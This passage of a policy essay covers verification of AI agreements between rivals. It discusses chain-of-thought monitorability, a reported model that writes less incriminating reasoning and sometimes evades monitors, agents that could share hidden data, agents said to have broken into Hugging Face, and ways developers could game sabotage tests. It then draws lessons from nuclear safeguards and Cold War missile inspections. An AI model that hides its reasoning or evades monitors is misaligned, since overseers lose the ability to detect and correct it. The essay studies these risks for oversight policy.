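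In almost every setting, monitors that read the chain of thought did much better than monitors that saw only actions and final answers. Models that reasoned for longer were easier to monitor. On one test, monitors did very poorly at telling from the reasoning that a model was trying to please the user. Monitorability barely changed over two of OpenAI's large reinforcement-learning runs, though OpenAI cautioned that two runs are little evidence and that much larger runs might give different results.

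The researchers also trained a family of models that spanned a hundredfold range of initial training compute, then gave them all the same reinforcement learning. A larger model does more computation for each token, so it can do more of its reasoning without writing it down. At equal ability, a smaller model that reasoned for longer was generally easier to monitor than a larger one that reasoned briefly. If the larger model uses 10 units of compute per token and solves a problem in 1,000 tokens, while the smaller one uses 2 units per token but needs 8,000 tokens, switching to the smaller model raises total compute from 10,000 units to 16,000.

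OpenAI calls this extra compute a monitorability tax, which is one form of the legibility tax. It also uses the term for a small loss of ability. If a developer used the same 16,000 units for longer reasoning by the larger model, the answers would be slightly better but much harder to monitor.

The researchers trained each model only once, and one differed noticeably from the rest. They tested ability on maths, science and coding tasks much like those in training, and did not account for the time that longer reasoning takes. For a system that has to respond to an incoming missile, that delay could matter more than the compute.

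Monitors also learned more when researchers asked a model follow-up questions, such as whether it had used the hint. Most of the gain came from the model's reasoning about the question, because its answers revealed less. An inspector might find this method useful, and would need the extra compute only when something seemed worth investigating.

### GPT-6 Astra

Less than nine months after that study, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra has more control over its chain of thought than Sol and is less likely to write incriminating information there. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the fuller safety document, which reports "significantly lower" monitorability across most lengths of output. In adversarial tests, Astra could sometimes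 evade OpenAI's monitors.

OpenAI found no sign that Astra conceals messages inside ordinary-looking text, and considers it better behaved overall. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. That is encouraging, but a less readable model could also draw fewer flags because the monitor detects less of its misbehaviour. OpenAI still describes preserving monitorability as a core research goal, and says the results show a need for methods that do not depend on the chain of thought.

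The cause of the decline is uncertain. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, note that Astra can do many more tasks without any written reasoning, and that press reports said it has a looped design. OpenAI has not categorically confirmed those reports. Other developers have seen similar changes. Google DeepMind said its Gemini 4 Argon was harder to monitor than past models, though still legible, and Anthropic raised concerns about its most powerful models.

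OpenAI's candour about Astra drew a lot of criticism, but the company released the model anyway. Davies and Bearman conclude that reputation alone may not be enough to preserve monitorability. Monitoring also has practical value. OpenAI has said that if its chain-of-thought monitors had been running, they would probably have caught the agents that broke into Hugging Face.

### How large a tax an agreement could bear

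About seven months before Astra's release, the Frontier Model Forum recommended that developers publish monitorability tests and consider the scores in their design decisions. It also advised them, "all else equal", to avoid training the chain of thought to look nice and to prefer architectures that need written text for long reasoning. The preference for such architectures would lapse once other methods could show as much about a model's thinking. Because the Forum says other considerations may override its advice, a developer could follow all of it and still release a model like Astra, if it judged that the gains outweighed the loss of monitorability.

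Delaney, Guest and Araujo describe a coordination problem in *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. Every developer might be better off if they all kept their models monitorable, but each may fear that a competitor will switch to a cheaper, unreadable design. The paper considers voluntary agreements between companies, domestic policy and international agreements. Which of these is needed depends on how the monitorability tax, the overall cost to a developer of staying monitorable, compares with the benefit to society.

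If keeping AI reasoning readable added 5% to a company's costs, a voluntary promise to do so might hold, because breaking it would gain the company little and could damage its reputation. At 50%, each company would have a strong reason to break the promise quietly. A law that bound all domestic companies would remove much of the temptation, but it would not bind foreign ones. If the added cost were high enough to make a whole country fall behind, only an international agreement would help. If it exceeded the benefit to society, no agreement would be worth making.

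Nobody has a reliable estimate of this tax. OpenAI measured something different, because it compared models that all reason in text. The larger worry is how much companies could save by giving up text altogether. In an informal poll taken around the time of the think tank's paper, technical AI safety people's median guess was a tenfold gain in efficiency by the time AI reaches general human ability, but they disagreed hugely. One of the paper's authors guessed that companies would probably abandon text if staying with it cost more than about three times as much. In the forum post *On keeping chains of thought monitorable*, that author is "pretty undecided" about the effort but still inclined to support it, and asks researchers to find cheaper ways to train models whose reasoning stays readable.

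If those guesses are roughly right, a voluntary agreement would not last, and an international one would have to withstand strong incentives to cheat. The section "Who gives up what when rivals agree to readable AI" returns to how rivals might bargain over such a sacrifice.

### A banned design or a required test result

In 2026, AI safety researchers also disagreed about what a commitment should say. Some wanted developers to promise not to build models that reason at length in internal vectors, and not to train against the chain of thought. Others wanted developers to commit to an outcome, under which they could use a model, even internally, only if tests showed that it could not carry out serious sabotage without a monitor catching it. The monitor could read the text and use any available method of reading the network.

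Requiring that a model's reasoning can be monitored targets the danger itself. A developer that learned to read internal vectors could let its models reason in them. The rule would also cover a model that became harder to monitor simply because it was larger, which a ban on particular architectures would allow. It is also easier to persuade a company to drop a design once there is evidence that the design does harm.

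This evidence comes late, after the developer has paid for the training run and wants to release the model. Retraining is extremely expensive, so if the model failed the test, the developer would probably prefer a small repair and argue that it was enough. The parties would also argue about how hard testers should push the model to misbehave. The tests cover only misbehaviour that somebody thought of, whereas a person reading the model's reasoning may notice something new. A new architecture might also pass at first but cause each later model to gain more hidden reasoning than it otherwise would. By the time the tests showed a problem, the developer could be too dependent on the architecture to give it up.

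A limit on architecture can be precise, and developers can apply it before spending anything on training. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) suggests a suitable measure, opaque serial depth, which it takes from Google DeepMind. This is the length of the longest computation a model can do without a readable intermediate step. In the earlier example, it is about 100 for the ordinary model and 1,000 for the looped one. Companies could report it as a multiple of an open-weight model's depth, without disclosing their design.

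Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, asks for transparency rather than a ban. It wants companies to report the depth of every model, including prototypes, that matches the best public models of six months earlier, because a design is easier to abandon early. It also wants them to publish a policy on which architectures they consider risky, what evidence would show that one is safe, and how they weigh performance against monitorability.

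Depth does not capture every way that AI reasoning can become hard to read. Several AI agents might communicate unseen by sharing internal data in ways that barely increase the depth. Text can also drift away from ordinary language even if the architecture stays the same. Davies and Bearman mention an OpenAI report on misbehaving agents in which plain-language versions appear beside the agents' own reasoning, presumably because readers would have struggled with the original.

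The architecture limit is easier to check, because an inspector with white-box access could work out the network's depth from the program that defines it. An owner could not easily break the limit in a system that inspectors had examined, but it could stay within the limit and still lose monitorability by building a larger model or letting agents exchange vectors. The required test result covers both cases, but rivals could evade it more easily. An owner who runs the tests can push the model gently, choose easy scenarios or train the model on the scenarios in advance.

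A ban on training against the reasoning text would be even easier to evade. Such training leaves no trace in the code that defines the network, and nobody can yet detect it from the weights with confidence, so an inspector would need records of the training run.

The rules can be combined. Davies and Bearman describe a proposal by Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan of Google DeepMind to preserve transparent architectures through developers' commitments or regulation. Any developer that departed from the chain of thought would have to show that monitorability had not suffered. This would help rivals because the readable design would stay in place if they could not agree on test results.

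### What outsiders can check now

Delaney and colleagues sketch verification measures for each kind of agreement and urge governments to start building the means of verification before they need them. Developers' current disclosures are a long way from that. Davies and Bearman audited what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had published up to mid-October 2026. They broke monitoring down into five conditions, each of which depends on the ones before it, and chose something for developers to disclose about each. All three developers received the same marks:

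| Condition | Proposed disclosure | Mark for each developer |
|---|---|---|
| The model reasons in text and needs to | Qualified outsiders get the raw text and relevant details of the architecture | Partial |
| People can read the text | A score from 0 (unintelligible) to 4 (easy to follow) | Partial |
| The text reflects the actual computation | Results from several tests, since no single test catches every kind of mismatch | Partial |
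| The monitor catches harmful behaviour | The share of harmful behaviour that gets past it | Partial |
| The text helps the monitor | The monitor's performance with and without the text | Full |

A partial mark typically means that the developer tested only one kind of task, published the result in a research paper instead of with the model, or gave summaries rather than raw data. Davies and Bearman see the marks as evidence that full disclosure is feasible, because at least one developer has reported something on every item. But the developers define and measure the items differently, so a reader cannot compare models from different companies. Most of the figures also come from the developers' own private tests. Davies and Bearman recommend repeating the audit with evaluators who work inside the companies, or with an independent verification organisation.

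Several developers have already given METR raw chains of thought in a pilot study, and Google DeepMind says it may provide them to outside evaluators for specific purposes. Anthropic says it would generally try to share information about a model's architecture when that information is highly relevant to a risk assessment, but warns that it could easily leak. Redwood thinks an evaluator may not need to see the architecture, and could instead interview employees and give them a way to report false statements.

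That might work for companies in a single country whose laws protect whistleblowers. If North and South had such an agreement, an engineer in North who told South's inspectors about a hidden loop in a military model could face trial for espionage. South would need evidence from the model and the computers instead.

North would also have reasons to withhold the text. South could use it to train its own models, and text from a real naval crisis would reveal North's plans. The two sides could restrict inspection to exercises they design together, but then South would have to verify that North used the same model at sea.

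South's reactions could also make the model's written reasoning less informative. The Frontier Model Forum declines to recommend that companies publish chains of thought, because public criticism would push developers to clean them up. Inspection by a rival could have the same effect. If North's model wrote about sinking South's ships and South protested, North's easiest response would be to train the model not to write such things, whether or not its actions changed. An agreement would have to let North's model write hostile thoughts without penalty, and judge the text by how well inspectors could predict the model's actions from it.

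## Nuclear safeguards: checking a plant against its declared design

If South's inspectors read the reasoning of North's AI, they would still have to confirm that the system matched the description North had given them. Nuclear inspectors have compared buildings with declared designs for decades. Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, states without nuclear weapons let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, check that their nuclear material stays in peaceful use. Their agreements with the IAEA follow a model text, *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), which specialists call by its document number, INFCIRC/153.

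Under the model text, a state may choose any type of reactor or enrichment plant, provided that it describes the plant to the Agency and lets inspectors confirm the description. Safeguards are therefore a good precedent for requiring a declared design, but a weaker one for requiring that the design itself be easy to read.

### The questionnaire and the building

The operator first fills in a questionnaire about the plant's purpose, capacity, location and layout. The questionnaire also covers the form of the nuclear material, the route it takes, the features that help inspectors contain and count it, and the operator's accounting procedures. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) uses a similar form for its domestic checks. ONR's *Research and Power Reactors Design Information Questionnaire* (2026) is marked "highly confidential", and anyone who receives a completed copy has to sign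 for it.

Article 8 of the IAEA's standard agreement lets the Agency ask only for the minimum information it needs to safeguard nuclear material. If the state considers some design information particularly sensitive, the Agency must be prepared to examine it on the state's premises and leave it there. Rivals could treat an AI model's weights the same way.

Inspectors then check the description at the site. The IAEA's (2014) guide for states separates examining the documents from verifying the building, and covers visits to plants still under construction. According to *IAEA Design Information Verification Authorities for Small Modular Reactors*, inspectors check components against the declared design before builders integrate them and close them off. The Agency also keeps a list of essential equipment, the items the plant needs to run as declared, so inspectors know what to look for on later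 visits.

Those visits continue after the plant opens, because operators modify plants. Inspectors compare what they see with their earlier records. *Modern Safeguards Tools for Efficient and Effective Design Information Verification* describes tools that help them, based on lasers, radar, X-ray fluorescence and infrared imaging. A laser scanner measures the shape of a room, and an infrared camera can show pipes and slabs that the eye would miss. The work is still laborious, and *Design Information Verification for Nuclear Safeguards* lists the volume of data, the operators' commercial secrets and the complexity of the plants among the difficulties.

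Builders of some small modular reactors plan to make major components in a factory and assemble them on site, so an inspector who waits at the site will arrive too late to see inside them. The problem is worse for AI systems, because they are mostly built during training and inspectors can learn little about that process from the finished weights.

### Why the measurements depend on the drawings

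An enrichment plant shows why inspectors need the layout before they can measure anything useful. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the kind that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors need 3% to 5%, and bombs usually about 90%. Suppose a plant declares the following for one year:

| | Uranium (tonnes) | Share of uranium-235 | Uranium-235 (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed | 100 | 0.71% | 0.71 |
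| Product | 10 | 4.4% | 0.44 |
| Waste | 90 | 0.3% | 0.27 |

Inspectors can weigh the cylinders, measure the enrichment and confirm that the product and waste add up to the feed, in both total uranium and uranium-235. If the operator had removed some of the product, the totals would be less than the feed.

An operator could add a pipe that is missing from the drawings and feed in 6 undeclared tonnes of natural uranium, which would fit in one standard feed cylinder. The plant could turn this into about 600 kg enriched to 4.4%. Running that through again could yield about 25 kg at 90%, roughly enough for one bomb, and the accounts for the declared cylinders would still balance.

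Inspectors can rely on their weighing only if they know where the plant's pipes run. A scale on the feed line measures all the feed only if there is no other feed line, and a seal on a valve is useless if gas can flow around the valve. Inspectors use the declared layout to divide the plant into areas, measure what crosses each boundary, and decide where to put seals, cameras and sensors.

Fitting this equipment into a finished plant can be expensive, so the Agency encourages designers to allow for it from the start, a practice it calls safeguards by design. The practice is voluntary, and IAEA guidance stresses that it adds no new requirements. It is the closest nuclear equivalent of a legible architecture.

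### Letting inspectors into the centrifuge halls

Most modern enrichment plants use centrifuges, which spin uranium gas so fast that the heavier atoms drift outwards. One machine separates the atoms only slightly, so engineers pipe many together into a cascade, and how they connect the machines helps determine how enriched the product is. Inspectors would like to see the cascades to learn what a plant can make, but operators prefer to keep visitors out because the machines are commercial secrets and another state could use their design to make bomb material.

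*The Hexapartite Safeguards Project* (Walker, 2017) reports that arguments over access to centrifuge halls delayed a standard approach to safeguards for more than a decade. In November 1980, six countries with centrifuge technology (Australia, Britain, Japan, the Netherlands, the United States and West Germany) began a joint project with the inspectorates of the IAEA and Euratom, the European nuclear body. At first it was unclear whether they would even agree to talk. Other governments suspected that the United States wanted to stop them from enriching uranium at all, and West Germany and Japan disagreed with the United States about whether safeguards should look for undeclared material.

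The participants set aside their disagreement about purpose and negotiated over measures. An American working paper for the project set out a range of inspection strategies that differed in how much access inspectors would have to the cascade areas. The participants chose what they called limited-frequency unannounced access. Inspectors could enter the cascade halls without warning, but only a limited number of times, and would do the rest of their work outside. Menzel, in *Safeguards Approach for Gas Centrifuge Type Enrichment Plants*, describes this as the best way to get credible safeguards while protecting sensitive information and limiting the burden on the operator. *Gamma techniques for IAEA safeguards at centrifuge enrichment cascades* dates the conclusion to 4 February 1983 and adds that the approach should apply equally to all the technology holders, so no country would open its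 halls while a competitor kept its own closed.

Inspectors needed to know whether the pipes matched the declared arrangement and whether the gas in them was more enriched than it should be. Gamma rays coming through a pipe can indicate the enrichment without anyone opening it. Inspectors did not need to know what a rotor was made of or how fast it turned, so the inside of the machines stayed hidden. Operators had about two hours between an inspector's request and the visit to the hall, which was long enough to cover sensitive equipment but not to rebuild a cascade.

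A few surprise visits can have a good chance of detecting a forbidden activity if it is slow. Suppose inspectors come on 12 randomly chosen days a year and would notice any altered piping. If the operator needs 30 days to produce the forbidden material, the chance that at least one visit falls within that period is 1 − (335/365)¹², or about 64%. If it needs 60 days, the chance is about 88%.

The settlement covered only plants that already existed, were under construction or were firmly planned. By 1990 researchers were warning that a much larger plant would have more capacity that could be misused and more secrets to protect. Bargaining also continued after the settlement. In *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, an oral history from the American government laboratory PNNL, a former negotiator recalls working on the Hexapartite arrangements with Britain, the Netherlands and the United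 States in 1985.

Rivals discussing AI could borrow the method as well as the result. The six countries identified which facts inspectors needed, and these differed from the facts operators most wanted to protect. This separation may be harder for AI because, to predict what a system will do, an inspector needs to know its objective and beliefs, which a military owner would least like to share.

### Iran and the date of declaration

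A declaration is much less useful if it comes late. Code 3.1 of the Subsidiary Arrangements, the detailed terms that accompany a safeguards agreement, sets the deadline. The original version required design information for a new plant "normally not later than 180 days" before the plant was due to receive nuclear material. The modified version requires it as soon as the state decides to build the plant or authorises its construction, whichever is earlier.

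Suppose a government approves a plant in January 2027 and expects to supply it with uranium in January 2032. Under the original rule, the government could wait to tell the Agency until July 2031, when the walls would be up and much of the piping out of sight. Under the modified rule, it would have to tell the Agency four and a half years earlier, and inspectors could watch the construction.

Iran accepted the modified rule in 2003 and announced in 2007 that it was going back to the original. In September 2009 it told the Agency about an enrichment plant near the city of Qom, now known as Fordow. Iran could claim that this was early enough under the original rule, but *Iran Violated International Obligations on Qom Facility* (Acton, 2009) concluded that it had broken the modified rule. The legal question is whether a state can withdraw from such an arrangement alone, and the Agency and the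 EU hold that it cannot. A text of the Agency's Board of Governors (IAEA, 2026) also cites a 2010 Security Council resolution that obliges Iran to apply the modified rule.

In February 2021, Iran again stopped applying modified Code 3.1, the rule that requires states to give the IAEA early design information for new nuclear facilities. According to the IAEA's June 2026 report, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement*, Iran is the only state with significant nuclear activities and a comprehensive safeguards agreement that does not apply the rule. Iran has announced plans for several new reactors and published locations without sending the Agency early design information for any of them.

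Iran has also changed a plant without declaring the change. In January 2023 inspectors found two cascades at Fordow connected in a way "substantially different" from the declared mode of operation, as Asharq Al-Awsat's *IAEA Report Chides Iran for Undeclared Change to Fordow Uranium Enrichment Set-up* reported. The Agency protested that the change undermined its ability to adjust its safeguards, according to Crisis Group, while the head of Iran's nuclear organisation called the report incorrect. The routine worked here because inspectors could compare the pipes with a declared arrangement.

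Design checks worked much less well at Isfahan. Iran declared a new enrichment plant there on 12 June 2025, and inspectors were due to visit the next day, according to Libnanews' *Iran* (2026). Israel attacked Iran on 13 June, and the United States joined on 22 June. The Agency cancelled the visit and withdrew its inspectors. In February 2026 it offered to examine the design at the Iranian nuclear organisation's headquarters in Tehran instead, but by its June report it still did not know exactly where the plant was.

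### Inspections after the strikes

Iran's parliament and president suspended cooperation by law in July 2025. An agreement reached in Cairo that September set out how inspections could resume, but Iran terminated it in November. American and Israeli forces attacked again on 28 February 2026. From then until June, inspectors had access to only one of Iran's 22 declared nuclear facilities, the Bushehr power station, where they checked the building against its design and examined updated questionnaires.

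Iran argues that normal safeguards are impossible under attack. In February it told the Agency that they had become "legally untenable and materially impracticable" and were inconsistent with its essential security. In a paper circulated in June, Iran (2026) counts at least 17 waves of attacks on its nuclear facilities up to 4 April and maintains that it granted access to undamaged sites when the Agency asked. The Agency accepts that the attacks created an unprecedented situation but insists that a state cannot suspend its agreement.

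The two sides were no closer by the end of November. In September the Board referred Iran to the Security Council, the first such referral in 20 years. That month the United States, Britain, France and Germany complained that Iran was developing new facilities while ignoring the modified Code 3.1 (UK government, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran*, 2026). Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that the Agency then proposed smaller steps towards normal inspections, and that there was another visit to Bushehr in September. Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026) reports that the four Western governments accused Iran of "stonewalling" on 19 November.

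Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, had said days earlier that inspectors would not see the damaged sites until the war ended permanently and Iran's conditions were met, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's Arabic report *Grossi Rules Out Confirming That Iran's Nuclear Work Is Peaceful Without Inspectors* (2026). Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said on 29 November that the Agency could not demand inspections while refusing to condemn the strikes, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026). He also said that Iran had put sites underground because of the threat of attack.

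The Agency estimates that Iran held 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60% when the first attacks began, but it can no longer say how much exists now or where it is. This is not evidence that Iran has diverted any of it.

A state asked to declare its most important AI systems would also think of Iran's objection, that telling inspectors where a facility is and how it works would help an enemy bomb it. Whether or not Iran is sincere, an agreement between rivals would need some protection for what they declare, which nuclear safeguards did not provide in Iran's case.

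### Plants that nobody declared

Even perfect access to declared plants would leave a larger gap, because checking a plant against its declared design does not reveal buildings left out of the declaration. Inspectors had regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear sites and checked the material there. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors with much wider powers discovered that Iraq had been running a secret programme to enrich uranium, some of it on a site the Agency had been visiting.

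The model agreement already covers all nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities, declared or not. In practice, inspectors concentrated on what states reported, and West Germany and Japan had disputed whether inspectors should do more. The discovery in Iraq largely settled that argument. Experience in North Korea and South Africa also shaped the reform. Samples suggested that North Korea had more plutonium than it had declared, and South Africa had built and dismantled nuclear weapons. According to an IAEA brochure, the Agency could make some of the changes under existing agreements but needed new legal authority for others.

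The Board of the International Atomic Energy Agency approved the Model Additional Protocol in May 1997. A state that adopts it gives the Agency a wider declaration about its nuclear activities and lets inspectors visit more places, usually at 24 hours' notice and sometimes at two hours or less. Inspectors can take dust samples, which may contain traces of uranium that the state never reported. The state can still shield commercial secrets during a visit, and Britain's version (UK government, 2024) requires the Agency to take every precaution to protect them.

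The protocol binds only states that accept it, and it makes a secret plant riskier for its owner without ruling one out. Iran signed it in 2003 but has applied it only intermittently, most recently stopping in February 2021. The Agency says it cannot give credible assurance that Iran has no undeclared material or activities until Iran applies the protocol again.

### What would carry over to software

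Early notice would carry over well to AI. Under draft UK government rules (2026), an operator changing a nuclear plant's purpose would declare a preliminary design when it decides on the change, the final design at least 200 days before the change starts, and then the plant as built. An AI developer could declare the objective and architecture before training, the final plan before the main run, and the finished system afterwards, and repeat the process when it retrained the system for another purpose. Iran's dispute suggests that the parties would argue about what counts as a decision to build. They would need to settle whether building a small prototype counts, since a developer may abandon the readable design at that stage.

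Changes would be easier to detect in an AI system's weights than in a plant. A laser scan shows only roughly whether a room has changed, whereas a computer can reduce a file of weights to a short fingerprint that almost certainly changes if anyone alters a single number. But developers update their systems far more often than operators rebuild plants, and each legitimate update would change the fingerprint too.

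Surprise visits would lose most of their effectiveness with AI. Rebuilding a cascade takes time, but an operator can load a different model in minutes and restore the declared one before an inspector gets inside. If the operator used the forbidden model for only one day, 12 random visits a year would have about a 3% chance of falling on that day, compared with 64% for a month of secret enrichment. Missile inspectors could also rely on objects being large and slow to move. For AI, the checks would have to run continuously on the computers themselves.

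Material accounting is the nuclear safeguard that applies least well to AI. If someone takes 25 kg of uranium from a store, the store weighs 25 kg less, but someone can copy an AI model without changing the original. The closest equivalent to a material that inspectors can weigh is the computation used in training, which leaves signs such as heavy electricity use. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) points out that inspectors cannot tell AI training from, say, a climate simulation by power use alone. He found that none of the European, American and British schemes he reviewed had an independent technical way to check the computation that developers report. Inspectors would also have to search for undeclared data centres, a problem much like that of finding undeclared nuclear sites in Iraq.

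Ansari would judge the hardware by the standard he attributes to the Agency, that a device need not resist every attack as long as it shows evidence of tampering, as a broken seal does. The chip-level meters that a treaty would need most are among the least developed of the tools he surveys. He cites an estimate that such mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to carry them.

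## Missile treaties: letting an adversary measure your weapons

Nuclear safeguards cover material in peaceful use, so their inspectors do not examine weapons. In the last years of the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union let each other measure missiles that were ready to fire. Each wanted its rival to learn one fact about a missile and as little else as possible, so they had to agree on the instruments as well as the limits.

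### One warhead or three

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. The Soviet Union had to destroy its SS-20s but could keep the SS-25, which had a range of 10,500 km, and it planned to convert some SS-20 bases to SS-25 bases. Launch vehicles carried both types of missile in sealed canisters. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment*, American negotiators feared that a canister on a converted base might hide an SS-20, and argued that the missiles could be distinguished only by their number of warheads, three on the SS-20 and one on the SS-25. After long discussion, the Soviet Union agreed to let inspectors measure the neutrons that came through the wall of a closed canister. According to *Radiation detection in treaty verification*, from the American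 weapons laboratory Sandia, this was the treaty's only verification provision that dealt with the nuclear parts of the weapons.

The inspectors first needed to know what neutron readings a single warhead produced. The *Memorandum of Agreement Regarding the Implementation of the Verification Provisions* of December 1989 set out the procedure. The Soviets presented nine canisters of each type, and the Americans picked two of each. Soviet staff took readings at 57 points on a grid under each canister, and at more points along its top and side, while the Americans watched. The Americans then chose one canister of each type for the Soviets to open, to confirm that it held the declared missile.

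On later visits, the team chose up to ten of the points under a canister and up to four on top. If every reading was within 50% of the SS-25 benchmark for that point, the missile counted as permitted. If any reading fell outside that range, the Soviets had to open the canister. The team could also have one canister opened at each site regardless of the readings.

The extra opening guarded against tricks that a neutron count might miss, such as an SS-20 with two of its warheads removed. Suppose a base had nine canisters and three held disguised SS-20s. Opening one at random would reveal a disguised missile a third of the time, and five such inspections would reveal at least one about 87% of the time.

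The Soviets also had to worry that the detector might secretly record more than a neutron count. So the Americans had to bring three detectors, and the Soviets chose one to buy and keep. Thirty days after receiving it, they would say whether the Americans could use that model. They could also partly dismantle the other two, as long as the Americans were present and the devices still worked afterwards. If only one of the three contained a hidden recorder, the Soviets would have had a one-in-three chance of buying that one. Between inspections, the detectors stayed on Soviet soil in tamper-proof American containers, inside a store that needed both sides' keys.

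### An X-ray that could see only the edges

American inspectors also lived beside the missile factory at Votkinsk and checked what left through its gate. They built an X-ray machine there, called CargoScan, to confirm that each missile leaving by rail was an SS-25 and not an SS-20. An X-ray strong enough to pass through a railcar could also have shown the Americans how the Soviets built their solid-fuel motors.

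The agreed image therefore covered only the second stage and a small margin at each end, about 3.4 metres of the missile's length. Within that length it could show only two strips, along the top and bottom edges, and nothing within 69.5 cm of the missile's centre line, which left out the middle of the motor. The strips were enough to measure the stage's length and compare its outline with an SS-25's. Soviet staff fixed radiation detectors to the railcar, inside and outside the permitted zone, to check where the beam had gone. They could also shield the rest of the missile. If the image strayed outside the zone, the Americans had to erase it while the Soviets watched, and start again.

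The Soviet Union had the right to similar equipment at an American missile plant in Magna, Utah. The agreement limited that equipment's image resolution to no better than 10 mm.

The Moscow Times (2015) reports that CargoScan was the only part of the verification system to run late, because the machine was complex and the two sides had many details to settle. Senator Jesse Helms, who had opposed the treaty, cited the delay to argue that nobody could verify peace.

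The measurements worked. By June 1991 each side had used the 60 short-notice inspections it was allowed in the first three years, and both had destroyed all the INF missiles they had declared. The treaty later broke down over a different weapon. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* describes American complaints from 2013 onward that Russia had built a ground-launched cruise missile, the 9M729, with a banned range. Russia denied it, and the United States left the treaty in 2019. The right to inspect had expired in 2001, and a neutron count would not have shown how far the missile could fly.

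### Flight-test data in the open

Engineers who test a missile need to know what happens inside it, so the missile radios back measurements, called telemetry, such as engine pressure and acceleration. A rival's antennas can pick up the signal too, and the rival can read it unless the owner encrypts it.

The United States and the Soviet Union signed START I in 1991 to limit their long-range missiles and warheads. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American advocacy group, the treaty's telemetry rules required each side to take measurements during every flight test, broadcast them unencrypted except in limited cases, and give the other side copies of the tapes, along with acceleration profiles and the data needed to interpret them.

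Analysts can use an acceleration profile to work out a missile's mass, which equals thrust divided by acceleration. If they know that a motor produces 300,000 newtons of thrust, and the missile's instruments show an acceleration of 60 metres per second squared just before the motor burns out, the missile's mass at that point is 5,000 kg. If the empty stage accounts for 1,000 kg of that, it is carrying the other 4,000 kg, which limits how many warheads could be on board. A side that encrypted its telemetry could test a missile with a heavier load than it had declared, and the other side might not find out.

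The same data would help a rival judge how well the missile worked, and perhaps how to shoot it down. The owner accepted this in exchange for equivalent data from the other side, and under the US State Department's *Releasability of Telemetric Information*, neither could publish the other's data without agreement. The two countries also gave each other the machines needed to play the tapes, according to the US State Department's *Provision and Installation of Equipment Necessary for and Equipment Related to Playback*. The owner made the tapes and could have altered them, but to go undetected, an altered tape would have had to match whatever the other side's antennas had recorded.

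For an AI developer, the closest equivalent would be to give a rival the logs of a training run. The developer does not have to broadcast anything during the run, so the rival would have no recording of its own to check the logs against.

When the United States and Russia negotiated New START, the 2010 successor treaty, Russia argued that it should no longer have to share telemetry, and the dispute helped delay the agreement. The final treaty kept a much weaker sharing requirement. An annex published by the US Defense Department required each side to give radio frequencies in advance only for launches whose data it intended to consider sharing. Either side could encrypt the telemetry from its other tests. The Daily Signal, then a publication of the conservative Heritage Foundation, complained that the parties had agreed on only one exchange a year and predicted that Russia would send data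 from its ageing missiles rather than the new ones it was developing.

The objection is fair, because an owner who chooses which test to disclose will probably choose the one that reveals least. But the United States also needed the data less than before, because New START did not limit the weight a missile could carry. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* offered another reason for the looser rules: after the Cold War, the two countries might both have been more confident that the other meant to comply.

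### After New START

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers each. It also kept on-site inspections, but these stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Two days later, *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentioned a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked about a replacement.

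Any such deal led to little. In October, *Садитесь, тройка!* (2026), an article in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, reported that Moscow and Washington had no formal arms control treaty, tacit understanding or talks. President Vladimir Putin had offered to keep the numerical limits for a time. The United States, which does not want to restrict its arsenal while China's grows, showed no interest and says it would accept a new agreement only if China joined. VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm* reports that on 20 October Putin's spokesman called the lack of a treaty "extremely dangerous" and asked for talks to resume urgently.

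Putin, Xi and Trump then met in Shenzhen in November. *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (Blinova, 2026), an article from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports that they agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks and repeated that nobody can win a nuclear war. This principle sets no limit that an inspector could check.

A few Cold War agreements remain in force, including one from 1971 on avoiding accidental nuclear war, but they don't limit arsenals. The United States and Russia can still watch each other by satellite, but neither has to admit inspectors under New START, share missile telemetry or leave it unencrypted. Rivals that build readable AI could end up in the same position, with systems that outsiders could read but no agreement giving them access.

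### Proving that a container is empty, and that it isn't

The neutron detector had a second use under START I, which treated nuclear and non-nuclear cruise missiles differently. Inspectors could check that a missile declared as non-nuclear gave off no more neutrons than its surroundings. The US State Department's *Procedures for the Use of Radiation Detection Equipment* sets the limit at the natural background count plus four times its square root, so a background of 100 counts gives a limit of 140. The host's staff measure the background, then take readings from the missile at up to four points chosen by the inspectors. The missile passes if it stays at or below the limit. To show that a container is not blocking radiation, the staff can put a small neutron source inside it and measure how much gets out.

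New START used the same idea. *New radiation detectors developed at Sandia used for New START inspections* (2018) describes equipment that American inspectors took to Russia to confirm that objects were non-nuclear. The *Menzingen Verification Experiment Report* (2023), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), describes a trial inspection that used radiation measurements for the same purpose, with procedures partly modelled on New START.

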